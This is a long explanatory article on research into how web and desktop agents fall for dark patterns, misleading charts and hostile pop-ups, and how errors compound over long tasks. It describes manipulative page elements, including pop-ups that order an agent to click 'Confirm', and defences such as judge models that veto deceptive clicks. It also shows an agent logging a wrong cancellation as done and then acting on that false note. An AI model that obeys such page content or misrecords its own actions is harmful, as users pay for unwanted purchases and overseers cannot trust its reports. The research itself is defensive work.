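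The four agents that shared a simple harness fell for 70.8% to 78.5% of the tricks on the generated sites. Of the two agents with more developed harnesses, Claude Sonnet 4 fell for 68.3% and OpenAI's o3 for 59.6%. The 200 human participants, who didn't know what the study was about, fell for 31.0%.

| Type | GPT-5 | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 62.5 | 50.0 | 54.5 |
| Urgency | 76.8 | 50.0 | 22.7 |
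| Misdirection | 50.9 | 56.3 | 23.3 |
| Social proof | 88.6 | 60.0 | 17.7 |
| Obstruction | 95.9 | 85.7 | 44.0 |
| Forced action | 65.0 | 66.7 | 33.8 |

*Percentage of attempts in which the trick worked, on the generated sites.*

People were no better than o3 at spotting sneaked-in extras, but claims about popularity fooled GPT-5 five times as often as they fooled people. Part of the gap may exist because the researchers tuned the tricks against an AI agent but not against people. The agent tried each task, and the software used the result to make the trick harder. This tuning can't be the main reason, because the gap was almost as wide on the real sites, where agents fell for 55.0% to 71.4% of the tricks and people for 33.4%.

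Ersoy and colleagues found a lower average, with six agents, all using GPT-4o, falling for a single dark pattern 41% of the time. Rates ranged from 12.1% for Agent-E to 72.3% for Skyvern. Their test, TrickyArena, consists of a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, with 14 dark patterns that the researchers can switch on or off.

Agents that fell for fewer tricks were not necessarily more careful. WebArena's agent fell for only 14.9% of the tricks, but it finished only 30.8% of the tasks even with no tricks present. An agent that fails early may never encounter the trick. In 50 recordings where an agent avoided the trick but failed the task, Ersoy and colleagues found agents that had stalled in front of a pop-up or given up before the trick appeared. Among the three agents that finished more than 70% of the tasks without tricks, Skyvern and BrowserUse fell for about 70%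 of the tricks, close to the DECEPTICON figure. DoBrowser was just as capable but fell for 46.2%, so competence alone doesn't determine how often an agent is misled.

### Missing the trick, or seeing it and carrying on

An agent may fall for a trick because it doesn't recognise the trick, or it may recognise the trick but go ahead because it puts finishing the task first. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for both causes in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They gave six agents one task for each of 16 dark patterns and read the reasons the agents gave for their actions.

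The reasons mostly fit the first explanation. No agent recognised more than six of the 16 tricks, and most recognised three or four. The agents avoided many more, but largely by luck. For example, in a task with emotionally loaded wording, GPT-4o made the right choice because it took the first item at a reasonable price, and its reasoning never mentioned the wording.

Luck of this kind may explain a conflict between the studies. In one study, all six agents resisted false urgency and claims about popularity, which are among the most effective tricks in DECEPTICON. An agent that takes the first acceptable product doesn't need information about popularity. An agent told to buy the "best" air fryer, as in one DECEPTICON task, has to find some evidence of quality, and the site's claims about popularity provide it.

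Tang and colleagues support the second explanation with cases where an agent noticed something and did nothing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted that a box for sharing personal data was already ticked, and concluded that they could leave it alone. This is weak evidence, because an agent can notice a tick without recognizing it as a trick. The evidence is stronger in a case where the shop slipped a duplicate item into the cart. Claude 3.7 saw two items where the user wanted one, and checked out anyway, while 70% of the people in the same study corrected the cart. However, an agent's written reasons don't always show what caused its action, and OpenAI's Operator gave its reasons only after the task, when asked.

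Cuvin and colleagues ran a more direct test by warning the four agents that shared a harness about the tricks. On average, the agents finished 23.4% of the tasks without help. They finished 42.6% when the prompt described dark patterns in general and told the agents to avoid them, and 58.3% when a second model examined each screen and named the deceptive element. Failure to recognize deception is therefore a large part of the problem, but not all of it, since these agents finished almost every task when there was no trick.

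We can't attribute the whole remainder to eagerness to finish. The second model may have missed some tricks, and some agents spotted a trick but then reasoned badly. One site asked, "Do you oppose not allowing us to share your personal information with third parties?" The agent called the double negative deceptive, worked out that opposing "not allowing" means allowing, and still answered yes to keep the data private.

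### Whether stronger models do better

In DECEPTICON, the share of tricks that worked rose from 38.5% against the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 73.7% against the 72-billion-parameter version. The share also rose, from 37.6% to 71.2%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash could write up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning instead of 256. More reasoning made no difference for o3.

Cuvin and colleagues give an example of how longer reasoning can lead an agent to fall for a misleading element. A pop-up urged the agent to buy "Air Fryer B" before it was gone forever. When Gemini was allowed little reasoning, it treated the pop-up as ordinary marketing, closed it, and bought a different air fryer. When allowed more, it also closed the pop-up, but later decided that the promotion might be a sign of a good product and bought Air Fryer B.

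However, the stronger settings also finished more tasks. The smallest Qwen model finished 11.7% and the largest 38.6%. In about half of its attempts, the smallest neither finished the task nor fell for the trick. It fell for 3.3 tricks for every task it finished, compared with 1.9 for the largest. For Gemini, the ratio hardly changed, from 2.3 to 2.6. A model that gets further through a task encounters more tricks, so these results don't show that a stronger model is more likely to fall for a trick once it reaches it.

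Newer models give the opposite result. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine online marketplaces in which each task has exactly one best product. In the steered version, the site promotes other products through sponsored slots, fees revealed late, scarcity claims and five other methods, though every fact it states is true. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time without steering and 17.3% with it.

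In the general shop, with steering on and little reasoning, GPT-5 never bought the best product, while GPT-5.5 bought it 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%. With high reasoning effort, Sol's rate rose to 90.0%. More reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's rate to about 50%, but the highest setting brought no further improvement.

The two studies disagree partly because they score agents differently. DECEPTICON measures whether the trick worked, so an agent that gets lost counts as having resisted it. CAVEAT measures whether the agent bought the right product, so the same agent counts as having failed. Weak agents therefore look better under DECEPTICON's scoring than under CAVEAT's. But scoring can't explain why Sol improved with extra reasoning, because even at low reasoning effort it bought the best product every time when the steering was off.

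That gain disappeared when Li and colleagues increased the number of products in the shop to 2,112, spread over 88 pages of results. Sol with high reasoning effort found the best product 90% of the time without steering, but in none of 50 attempts with steering. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product.

A smaller experiment suggests that a product's position affects whether agents buy it as well as whether they see it. The researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterward, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48.

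GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models in *CAVEAT*, was also tested on TrickyArena. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) reports that Luna fell for 29.5% of single tricks, and for at least one trick 54.4% of the time when a task had several. None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Honest buttons, misleading charts

An agent can also make mistakes on a page where every button is labeled accurately, if other information on the page is misleading. Suppose a bar chart shows demand of 92 units in one region and 96 in another, but the axis starts at 90. The second bar is three times as tall as the first, so an agent that judges demand by bar height will send extra staff to a region that barely needs them.

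*When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, October 2026) tested 13 models on 140 pairs of tasks in which an agent reads a chart on a dashboard, chooses an action on a form and submits it. The two versions of each task have the same pages, options and scoring, and differ only in the chart. One version has a clean chart, and the other has a chart with a misleading design from which a careful reader can still work out the right answer.

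Average success fell from 77.4% with the clean charts to 43.2% with the misleading ones. The newest models did best, but Claude Opus 4.8 still fell from 85.0% to 54.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 83.6% to 51.4%. GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.4 on the misleading charts, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower than Opus 4.6, although both did better than their predecessors on the clean charts.

In 689 cases, a model succeeded with the clean chart and failed with the misleading one. In 616 of them (89.4%), it chose the action that the misleading chart suggested. It picked the form's irrelevant option in only 25 cases and ran out of steps in the other 48. If the misleading charts had simply confused the models, they should have picked the irrelevant option more often, although that option may have been easy to rule out.

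A general warning about misleading charts raised six models' average score on those charts from 40.8% to 45.6%. The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 a detailed procedure for checking chart evidence, but this brought no clear improvement. The model solved 20 tasks it had previously failed and failed 17 it had previously solved. The agent has to check its answer against the chart's numbers. A warning not to click anything suspicious can't help, because nothing it clicks is suspicious. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 first selected "Groundwater" as the main source of water, then wrote out the shares (41.2% for surface water and 29.8% for groundwater) and corrected its choice before submitting.

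### Warnings and second opinions

The simplest defence is a warning in the prompt, which works best against obvious tricks. In DECEPTICON, describing dark patterns in the prompt helped mainly against urgency and social proof. In TrickyArena, the most effective prompts gave step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular trick. These cut susceptibility by about 32% on average, but the prompt writer has to know the trick in advance.

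Agents can fall for a misleading element even when their prompt includes a precise rule for catching it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) introduces WebDecept, which adds seven kinds of trick to a working online shop. One of them raises the checkout total to 120% of the true price. The strictest prompt told agents to check that the total equalled the items plus shipping and tax, and to stop if it didn't. GPT-5.1 resisted pop-ups and banners well, but it kept paying the inflated total even with this rule.

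The same advice can work much better when the harness builds it into the procedure. *CAVEAT* compares the two approaches using GPT-5.6 Terra. The prompt told the model to keep to the user's wishes, search widely and check before buying. The harness required it to write down the user's requirements before browsing and gave it a tool for checking whether the search was complete and the facts settled. Terra bought the best product 11.7% of the time with no help, 30.0% with the prompt and 66.7% with the harness. Extra effort can't explain much of the harness's advantage over the prompt, because the prompt also more than doubled the running time.

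A defence can also prevent deception by stopping the agent from doing much. Yang and colleagues therefore count safe completions, which are tasks the agent finished without falling for any trick. They compared several defences on the same agent, which used GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Defence | TrickyArena: tricked | TrickyArena: safe completion | WebDecept: tricked | WebDecept: safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
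| None | 29.5 | 60.2 | 37.5 | 28.6 |
| Warning in the prompt | 17.0 | 69.3 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| Second model names the trick | 27.3 | 62.5 | 12.4 | 29.5 |
| VIGIL, a general safety tool | 15.9 | 59.1 | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| Veer, which repairs the page first | 4.5 | 85.2 | 0.3 | 41.0 |

*Percentages. The TrickyArena columns cover tasks with a single trick.*

On WebDecept, VIGIL cut the share of tricks that succeeded by three quarters, but the agent completed only about a tenth of its tasks. The second model also prevented most of the deception, but it barely increased the number of tasks the agent completed safely. Veer, the researchers' own system, takes a different approach that matters most for pop-ups, so it is described with them below.

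### A person watching the agent

Tang and colleagues also tested human supervision. Each of 22 people did eight of the 16 tasks alone and watched Operator do the other eight on video, with the option of stopping it. The unweighted average avoidance rate across the 16 tricks was 72% when people worked alone and 85% when they supervised. With supervision, avoidance rose for ten tricks, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice changes a trick's avoidance rate by about nine percentage points.

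Much of the improvement may have come from Operator itself. In the earlier test without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the tricks and, on the other five, stopped to ask the user. Supervised runs went well on those 11, with avoidance above 90% on every one. On the five where Operator had asked, the rates were far lower:

| Trick | Person alone | Person supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked setting | 33.3 | 80.0 |
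| Confusingly worded question | 45.5 | 81.8 |
| Forced disclosure of data | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Unnecessary registration | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| Disguised information | 20.0 | 33.3 |

*Percentage of people who avoided the trick.*

When an agent stops to ask the user, its safety depends on the user's answer. Many participants approved the registration page because they were used to websites that demand an account. Similarly, 97.4% of the people in the study by Chen and colleagues accepted a privacy policy that contained malicious terms.

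Supervision also narrowed what people looked at. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked and never saw the alternatives. Others found it tiring to follow the agent's written plan and its actions on a split screen. People often avoided a trick by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. This counted as a success in the study, though the user would still have to do the task.

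### Training a model to veto clicks

*Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) presents DUDE, which puts a second model between the agent and the website. For each click the agent proposes, the second model receives the screenshot, the task and the click's position. It classifies the click as legitimate, ineffective or deceptive, and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. Only clicks classified as legitimate go through. Otherwise, the agent has to reconsider its action.

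The second model learns in two stages. The first is reinforcement learning with unequal penalties. A correct verdict earns γ, and a wrong one costs

α × ω × γ

Here α adjusts the penalty for unclear cases, such as a click near the edge of a button, and ω reflects how serious the mistake is. The value of ω is 1 for blocking a legitimate click and 10 for approving a deceptive one.

The unequal penalties should lead the model to approve a click only when the probability p that it is deceptive is below about 15%. If α = 1, then for a given confidence the average reward is (1 − p) − 10p for approving the click and p − (1 − p) for calling it deceptive, both multiplied by γ. The first is larger only when 1 − 11p > 2p − 1, which means p < 2/13. With equal penalties, the threshold would be 50%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the unequal weights, the share of fatal errors, in which the model approved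 a deceptive click, rose from 9.75% to 27.53%.

In the second stage, a separate model reads the remaining mistakes and condenses them into written advice, which goes into the prompt. This stage doesn't change any weights, so it also works with models that outsiders can't retrain.

Zhang and colleagues report that DUDE reduced deception by 53.8%, but the effect varied greatly between agents. UI-TARS-1.5-7B was the most often deceived. On 200 test tasks, the share in which it clicked something deceptive fell from 23.5% to 1.5%, and its success rate rose from 43.5% to 58.0%. With a smaller model as the judge, deception fell to zero, but the success rate also fell, to 35.5%. The other two agents started with deception rates of only 2% and 4%, or four and eight tasks, because they seldom clicked anything useful. Most of their large gains in success came from the judge rejecting clicks on empty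 background.

Neither stage of DUDE seems to have made Qwen3-VL-4B easier to deceive, although each stage used alone raised its deception rate, from a low 2.0% to 5.5% with the first and 4.5% with the second. Each stage also raised the agent's success rate. Among the attempts that ended in either success or deception, the deceived share was 24% without DUDE, 16% with the first stage alone and 23% with the second alone. Using both stages together brought the deception rate to zero.

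DUDE's own test uses still screenshots, and the evidence from live websites is less favourable. When Yang and colleagues tried the written advice in TrickyArena without the trained judge, the share of tricks that succeeded rose from 29.5% to 34.1% with one trick present and from 54.4% to 64.7% with several. On WebDecept it fell slightly, from 37.5% to 35.9%. The advice alone is evidently not a dependable defence, but none of these studies tested the advice and the judge together on a working website.

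### Amplifying a model's middle layers

*LaSM* (Yan, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, describes a method meant to make a model resist pop-ups without retraining it or adding a second model. A language model processes its input in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text and image, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the information at each position. The method multiplies the weights of both parts by a number α slightly above 1, but only in some of the middle layers.

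With α = 1.1, the attention scores in those layers grow by roughly 21%, because each score is a product of two quantities that both grow by 10%. Attention then concentrates more on whatever was already receiving the most. To choose the layers, the researchers first amplified all of them, then narrowed the range from each end until the results got worse. For Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, this left layers 7 to 18.

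The method was tested on 200 screenshots, each with 12 styles of pop-up. Some pop-ups contained only a command to click "Confirm", which is closer to prompt injection than to a dark pattern. Others matched the user's request, such as an offer of steak to someone ordering food. The model succeeded if it chose to close the pop-up.

| Model and pop-up text | No defence | LaSM | Prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
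| Qwen2-VL-7B, unrelated command | 18.9 | 66.4 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, matches the request | 14.8 | 68.3 | 92.7 | 99.8 |
| LLaVA-13B, unrelated command | 68.6 | 81.2 | 84.7 | 86.9 |
| LLaVA-13B, matches the request | 60.8 | 78.0 | 75.2 | 90.3 |

*Percentage of pop-ups closed.*

The prompt in the table adds one sentence, which tells the model to try closing the page if nothing on it is useful. It beats LaSM in three of the four rows, but the test favored it because every screenshot contained a pop-up, so the added sentence nearly told the model the answer. The supplement to *LaSM* reports that the prompt was much less reliable on screens that also contained working buttons for the task.

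LaSM is sensitive to its settings. In one set of trials with Qwen2-VL-7B, the success rate was 29.4% at α = 1.05, 94.8% at 1.10 and 16.1% at 1.30, so each new model needs its own careful search. It is also unclear why LaSM works. Yan and colleagues found that amplifying the middle layers drew more attention to the closing cross. But the model closed 8% of the pop-ups with no defence, less than 1% when they amplified only the attention part, and 85% when they amplified both parts, which suggests that better-directed attention is not the whole explanation.

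Gains were smaller over complete tasks. The researchers took 224 phone tasks that OS-Atlas-Pro-7B could finish without a mistake and inserted one pop-up into each. The agent finished 42 tasks without a defence, 55 with a warning prompt and 68 with LaSM. It finished 59 with both, fewer than with LaSM alone. With LaSM, the agent closed the pop-up in about 42% of the tasks but finished only 30%. Since it had finished all of them without pop-ups, the amplification must have caused errors in some of the other steps.

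### Pop-ups that an agent must not dismiss

In LaSM's screenshot test, closing the pop-up was always right, so a program that only clicked the cross would have scored 100%. On the Miramar's website, the same program could never cancel a booking, because it would close the "Cancel this booking?" pop-up without confirming. Login windows, requests to save a file and warnings about lost changes also need an answer.

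False alarms matter most when misleading pop-ups are rare. Suppose 5 of every 100 pop-ups are misleading, and a defence dismisses 4 of those 5 along with 10% of the legitimate ones. It dismisses 13 or 14 pop-ups, of which 9 or 10 are legitimate. A test that uses only misleading pop-ups can't measure how often a defence dismisses legitimate ones.

LaSM doesn't try to distinguish hostile pop-ups from legitimate ones. Its supplement argues that a hostile pop-up can look too much like a legitimate one to be identified by appearance, and that telling them apart depends on how well the underlying model understands the task. The researchers report that the agent still handled input boxes and confirmation dialogs correctly in the phone tasks, but they give no separate success rate for these elements.

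Veer avoids the choice between accepting and dismissing where it can. It works out from the user's instruction what the user has authorised. Before each action, it predicts the result and compares it with what was authorised. If a shop has added a warranty the user didn't ask for to the cart, pressing "Checkout" is still the right action, but it would buy the warranty too. Veer plans steps to remove the warranty, carries them out while checking that each one has worked, and then lets the agent check out. The same reasoning would apply to a pop-up with a pre-ticked box, where the agent should untick the box and then confirm.

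This only works if the site offers a way to undo the trick. In 90 of WebDecept's 315 cases, such as those with an inflated total, the test specifies no safe way to finish, and the agent should stop without buying.

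## How one mistake spreads through a long task

Cancelling one hotel booking takes a few steps, so an agent that makes one mistake per hundred steps will usually succeed. At the same error rate, it would almost never get through several hundred steps without a mistake. The harm depends on whether the agent corrects its mistakes and whether one mistake makes the next more likely.

### If every step carried the same risk

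Let p be the probability that the agent gets a step right. If errors are independent and any single error ruins the task, the agent completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task that an agent completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table applies both formulas to 30 steps, roughly the average for an OSWorld task, and to 318 steps, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0.

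| Steps without lasting harm | Success over 30 steps | Success over 318 steps | Length with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 4% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 86% | 20% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% | 693 steps |

The middle row describes an agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs half of its errors. These repairs help moderately on the short task, but they make success on the long task five times as likely.

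*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to time. It uses data from the research organisation METR, which tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and measured each task by how long it takes a person. Ord found that a constant chance of failure for each minute the task takes a person fitted the results about as well as METR's more complex curve.

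In this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete 64% of two-hour tasks. To succeed 99% of the time, an agent would be limited to tasks about a seventieth as long as its half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, so the model predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks, compared with METR's own estimate of 15 minutes.

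Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that a long task is a chain of subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents rarely recover from early mistakes.

### How a mistake leads to more mistakes

Suppose the traveller with two bookings at the Hotel Miramar asks the agent to cancel the 21 May stay, book a room in another town for that date, tell a colleague about the change and claim the refund. Early on, the agent misclicks and opens the details page of the 12 May stay.

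Opening the wrong booking page makes an agent's next choice harder. The page has the same layout as the correct one, with the same button labels in the same places. Only the date at the top differs, and an agent that overlooks it cancels the wrong stay.

The agent then records the mistake in its history as "21 May stay cancelled". Relying on that note, it books the other room, writes to the colleague and claims the refund. It doesn't misread or misclick anything in these steps, but the traveller now has two rooms for 21 May and none for 12 May, and the message and refund claim are wrong too. If the agent later sees the 21 May stay in the list of bookings, it may assume that the page has not refreshed.

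Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors in a model's history also cause new ones. Their task required no planning. The model received a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in the first group, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

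To separate how much of the decline came from earlier errors and how much from the growing length of the conversation, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each turn by whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an old error carried forward did not count twice.

Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no wrong answers, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They think it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a series of wrong answers, another one is likely.

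Telling models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing old turns reduced it. Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering showed no sign of the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Most current GUI agents reason before they act, so they may rarely copy their own mistakes in this way. But the reasoning models in the experiment did not refer back to their earlier answers, and they could probably recalculate the total from the words and the list. An agent at the Miramar can't recalculate which button it pressed, and if its note is false, it can reason carefully from that note and still reach the wrong conclusion.

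### Whether the risk rises or falls during a task

If mistakes lead to more mistakes, the risk per step should rise as a task goes on. METR's data at first seemed to show the opposite. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after a new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve to the data:

S(t) = exp[−(t/λ)ᵏ]

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, and λ sets the overall scale. The risk stays constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was 0.37.

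*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success rate against task length can't reveal what happens within a task, because it mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 0.1% risk of failure per step and the other half a constant 5%. The agent then completes 59% of the 30-step tasks and 49% of the 60-step tasks. So 41% of runs seem to fail in the first 30 steps, and only 17% of the remaining runs in the next 30. The risk per step appears to fall only because most runs on the hard tasks have already failed.

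Running each task twice helps show whether the risk of failure rises during a task. If the risk is constant within a task, the chance that two 30-step runs both succeed is exactly the same as the chance that one 60-step run succeeds. In the example, both 30-step runs succeed for 49% of tasks, the same share as for a single 60-step run. If the risk rose during a task, the 60-step figure would be lower.

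Zhao applied this comparison to METR's repeated runs and found no clear case of falling risk. In METR's older data, the results pointed to rising risk for all five leading models. In the newer data, they pointed to rising risk for nine of ten leading models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao used only tasks whose lengths came from timing people.

The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even where the results show rising risk, longer tasks may simply be harder per minute for an agent, without one error causing another. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to separate these explanations.

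### Long tasks on a graphical desktop

METR's tasks mostly involve code and text. For graphical software, the main evidence is OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files a travel expense claim. It must read the rules in a guide, find receipts in an email account and charges on a bank's website, copy personal details from an old report, and react to a message that arrives while it is working.

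A program checks the result of each task at 27 points on average. Epoch AI's chart uses the full completion rate, which counts only tasks where every check passes. The partial score is the average credit for the checks that pass. In June, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%.

These two numbers show that successes and failures cluster. If an agent passed each of 27 checks independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would pass all of them in less than one in ten million tasks. The agent actually passed them all in a fifth of tasks. Since a completed task earns full credit, it must have averaged about 43% on the rest.

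In *OSWORLD 2.0*, models completed a smaller share of longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer one. Partial scores on the long tasks were still high.

A constant risk per step would also make completion rates fall steeply as tasks get longer. Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on the older test, where tasks average about 30 steps. On OSWorld 2.0, it averaged 190 steps per task when it took one action at a time. At the same risk per step, it would complete 32% of tasks of that length, but it completed 18.5%. Opus 4.7 scores between 79% and 83% on the older test, which implies 8–14% over its 318 steps on OSWorld 2.0, and it completed 13.9%. Assuming a constant risk therefore predicts roughly the right drop for Opus 4.7 and too small a drop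 for Opus 4.8. We can't tell from these results whether the errors were independent, because the tests differ in more than length.

Some short tasks are hard for other reasons. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents, and 44.4% were hard. For example, an agent working from an outdated view of the screen has trouble closing a moving pop-up, which a person can do easily.

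Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of every model's activity. The agents left about 80% or more of the tasks unfinished, so the low share is unlikely to mean that they had few errors to repair. In one task, agents had to process purchase requests while new messages changed the budget and the approved suppliers, and they often stuck to a decision based on the first message. In the expense task, an agent read the rules and checked the bank charges, then submitted a claim that could still contain wrong fields or lack documents.

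### Newer scores, and what they measure

Scores have risen quickly since June. Snorkel AI, which supported the test's development, publishes an *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard with both measures for every run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranks first, with 44.3% full completion.

Two often-quoted figures look higher because they include credit for unfinished tasks. According to Steel, the 62.6% OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol and the 73.0% the company Simular reported for its agent Sai are both partial scores. Sai fully completed 28.3% of the tasks.

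| System | Full completion | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3 | 77.7 | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 77.9 | 62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39.3 | 69.6 | 50 |
| Simular Sai | 28.3 | 73.0 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3 | 62.7 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | 20.6 | 54.8 | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not reported | 72.6 | – |

*Percentages. The last column follows from the other two, because a finished task earns full credit. The Fable 5.1, Sai and Astra scores are the companies' own, as Steel lists them.*

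Sai and GPT-5.6 Sol finished almost the same share of tasks, but Sai's partial score was ten points higher because it got further through the tasks it failed. That progress may be useful to someone who can take over a half-finished expense claim, but it is of little use if the agent has already submitted the claim with a wrong amount.

The ranking is uncertain. Steel points out that Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for its Fable 5.1 run, and that OpenAI tested Astra on a subset that works offline. Snorkel's leaderboard also lists another run of Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with only 31.4% full completion. The two runs differ by 13 points, which is more than the difference between most neighbouring models in the table. Even the lower figure is well above the best result in June.

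Snorkel's page repeats the finding that the leading agents complete almost none of the longest tasks, but it doesn't break down the newer models' results by task length. An agent that completes 44% of all tasks may well complete some of the longest ones.

### What happens after a wrong step

A final score can't show where a run went wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore analysed 2,518 agent runs, most of which had a label for every step. A step counted as wrong if it led away from any path that could solve the task and the agent could have known better at the time. The researchers released 1,423 of the runs as a test set called TRAVERSE.

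The paper classifies most of the runs as computer use, but in these the agents typed commands into a text terminal and read the text that came back, without a graphical interface. The other runs involved repairing software or analysing biological data.

In the terminal runs, the next step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. In software engineering, the figures were 3.0% and 40.4%. Errors clearly come in clusters, as we would expect if one led to the next. But hard tasks would also produce clusters, because an agent makes many mistakes on a task that is too hard for it, whether or not those mistakes are connected.

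The paper's counts show that runs differed greatly in difficulty. Of the terminal runs, 55% had no mistakes. If every terminal run had carried the same 5.3% risk of a mistake after each correct step, only about a quarter of 25-step runs, which are close to the median length, would have had none.

These differences explain part of the clustering. In the terminal runs with at least one mistake, roughly 22% of the steps were wrong. If those errors had been scattered at random within those runs, 22% of the steps after a wrong step would also have been wrong, compared with about 10% of the steps after a correct one, because many correct steps came from runs without any mistakes. Errors would then have been about twice as common after a wrong step as after a correct one, but they were actually eleven times as common. The rest of the gap could come from errors causing more errors, or from some flawed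 runs being much worse than others. The step labels can't separate the two.

Rahman and colleagues tried to separate new mistakes from consequences of earlier ones by asking an AI judge to classify each mistake. The share that were new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. This supports the idea that mistakes spread, but a second judge agreed only moderately on which mistakes were new (a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

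The judge also found that faulty actions, such as invalid commands or repeating a command that had already failed, were the most common kind of mistake. They made up 45.1% of all mistakes, but only about a third of them were new. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes but 46% of first mistakes. Misperception accounted for only 1.5%, though it would probably be far more common among agents that work from screenshots, since a terminal gives its output as exact text.

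After a first mistake, 69.5% of runs failed. Software agents still solved about three quarters of such tasks, while terminal agents solved fewer than a fifth. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because software agents can tell from a failing test that something is wrong and from a passing one that the repair worked. Noticing the mistake made almost no difference by itself. Terminal agents recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed it and in 16% when they didn't.

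In about 43% of the failed runs, the annotators labelled every step correct, and the failure built up gradually from weak decisions. The paper also reports that about 84% of failed runs outside biology ended on a step that looked correct. That figure includes the runs with no labelled mistakes, which necessarily end that way. Without them, it would still be about 70%. The Miramar agent's run would also end on a step that looked correct, because the agent would complete the refund claim correctly but for the wrong stay.

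### Finding the first mistake automatically

If one early mistake can spoil a run, a program that finds that mistake would be valuable. General-purpose models do this poorly. GPT-5.5, the best of six models on the terminal runs, picked the exact step of the first mistake 32.3% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best on the software engineering runs, did so 26.8% of the time. They came within three steps about half the time.

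Rahman and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Scout, with four billion parameters. It first learned from written analyses that explained the correct label for each step, and then by reinforcement learning. The difficulty was to design a reward that a lazy strategy couldn't exploit. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and R_i the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. Averaging the two would give a score of 0.5 for approving every step, without catching a single mistake. For failed runs, the researchers used the product instead:

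reward = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict on the whole run is right, otherwise 0)

Approving every step makes R_i zero, and rejecting every step makes R_c zero, so the first term gives no reward for either strategy. The second term gives Scout something to learn from before it can find individual mistakes.

Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the larger models. The researchers also used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices from the same attempts succeeded 84.3% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, Scout raised the success rate from 75.6% to 78.0%. Most of its training examples came from terminal tasks, which may explain the smaller gain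 on software repairs.

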